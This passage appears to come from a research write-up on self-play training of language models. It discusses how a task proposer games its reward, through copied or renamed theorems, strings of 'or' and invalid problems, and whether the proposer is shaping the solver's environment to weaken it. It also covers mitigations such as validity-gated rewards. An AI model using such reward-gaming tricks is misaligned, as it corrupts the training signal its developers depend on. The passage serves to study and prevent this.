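| Checking proofs | Training on wrong answers | Correct but pointless problems |
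| Scoring relevance and clarity | Convoluted or unrelated problems | Flaws that the judge does not recognise |

The evidence for hiding the reference is indirect. *CompassPlay* hid it in the coding experiments and showed it in the theorem-proving experiments, but these experiments also differed in subject, type of reference and whether the proposer and solver shared a network. Showing and hiding the same reference in one setting would be a better test. A proposer might also learn something about a hidden reference from its rewards, although a large and varied reference would make that less useful.

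Filtering bad tasks out of the solver's training doesn't necessarily stop the proposer from earning reward for them. *Learning to Optimize through Solver-Grounded Self-Play* multiplies the proposer's reward by a validity check, so an invalid problem earns nothing. *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* gives a reward of −0.8 for a valid bug that the solver always or never repairs, and a lower reward for an invalid bug. A small amount of human-written material can also help, as in *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision*, where it kept the variety and length of the questions stable.

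### Environment shaping or a poor measure

These failures can reasonably be called environment shaping, because training on the proposer's tasks changes the solver, and the solver's failures determine the proposer's future rewards. In the ungated run with an agreement reward for the solver and a truth-based reward for the proposer, the solver ended up right on only 0.2 per cent of the test programs. The proposer's tasks had helped to produce this solver, and a proposer rewarded for the solver's failures to match the true output would then earn close to the maximum for almost any task.

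Most of these tricks can be classed as ordinary exploitation because they work without any later effect. A renamed theorem earns its reward as soon as the system compares the two gradients, and a string of "or" does so once the solver has attempted it. Both would earn just as much if the solver never trained on them. In Bank Heist, by contrast, the banks moved only after the car had left the maze and come back. A program with a random output looks more like the noisy television, but the proposer's reward for it still comes from the solver's immediate attempts.

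The copied theorems and the strings of "or" are better described as exploitation. The proposer's job was already to shape the solver's environment, and it did this badly because its reward was a poor measure of a task's usefulness. The ungated collapse is harder to classify. The proposer's tasks contributed to it, but the solver's own agreement reward drove it, and nothing suggests that the proposer learned to write those tasks because they would weaken the solver.

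Context swapping, in which designers rotate several proposers among several solvers, could help to separate the two explanations. Any damage that one proposer did to a solver would then benefit the next proposer. Copying would probably continue because its reward is immediate, but a habit that brought reward only by weakening the solver should become less common.
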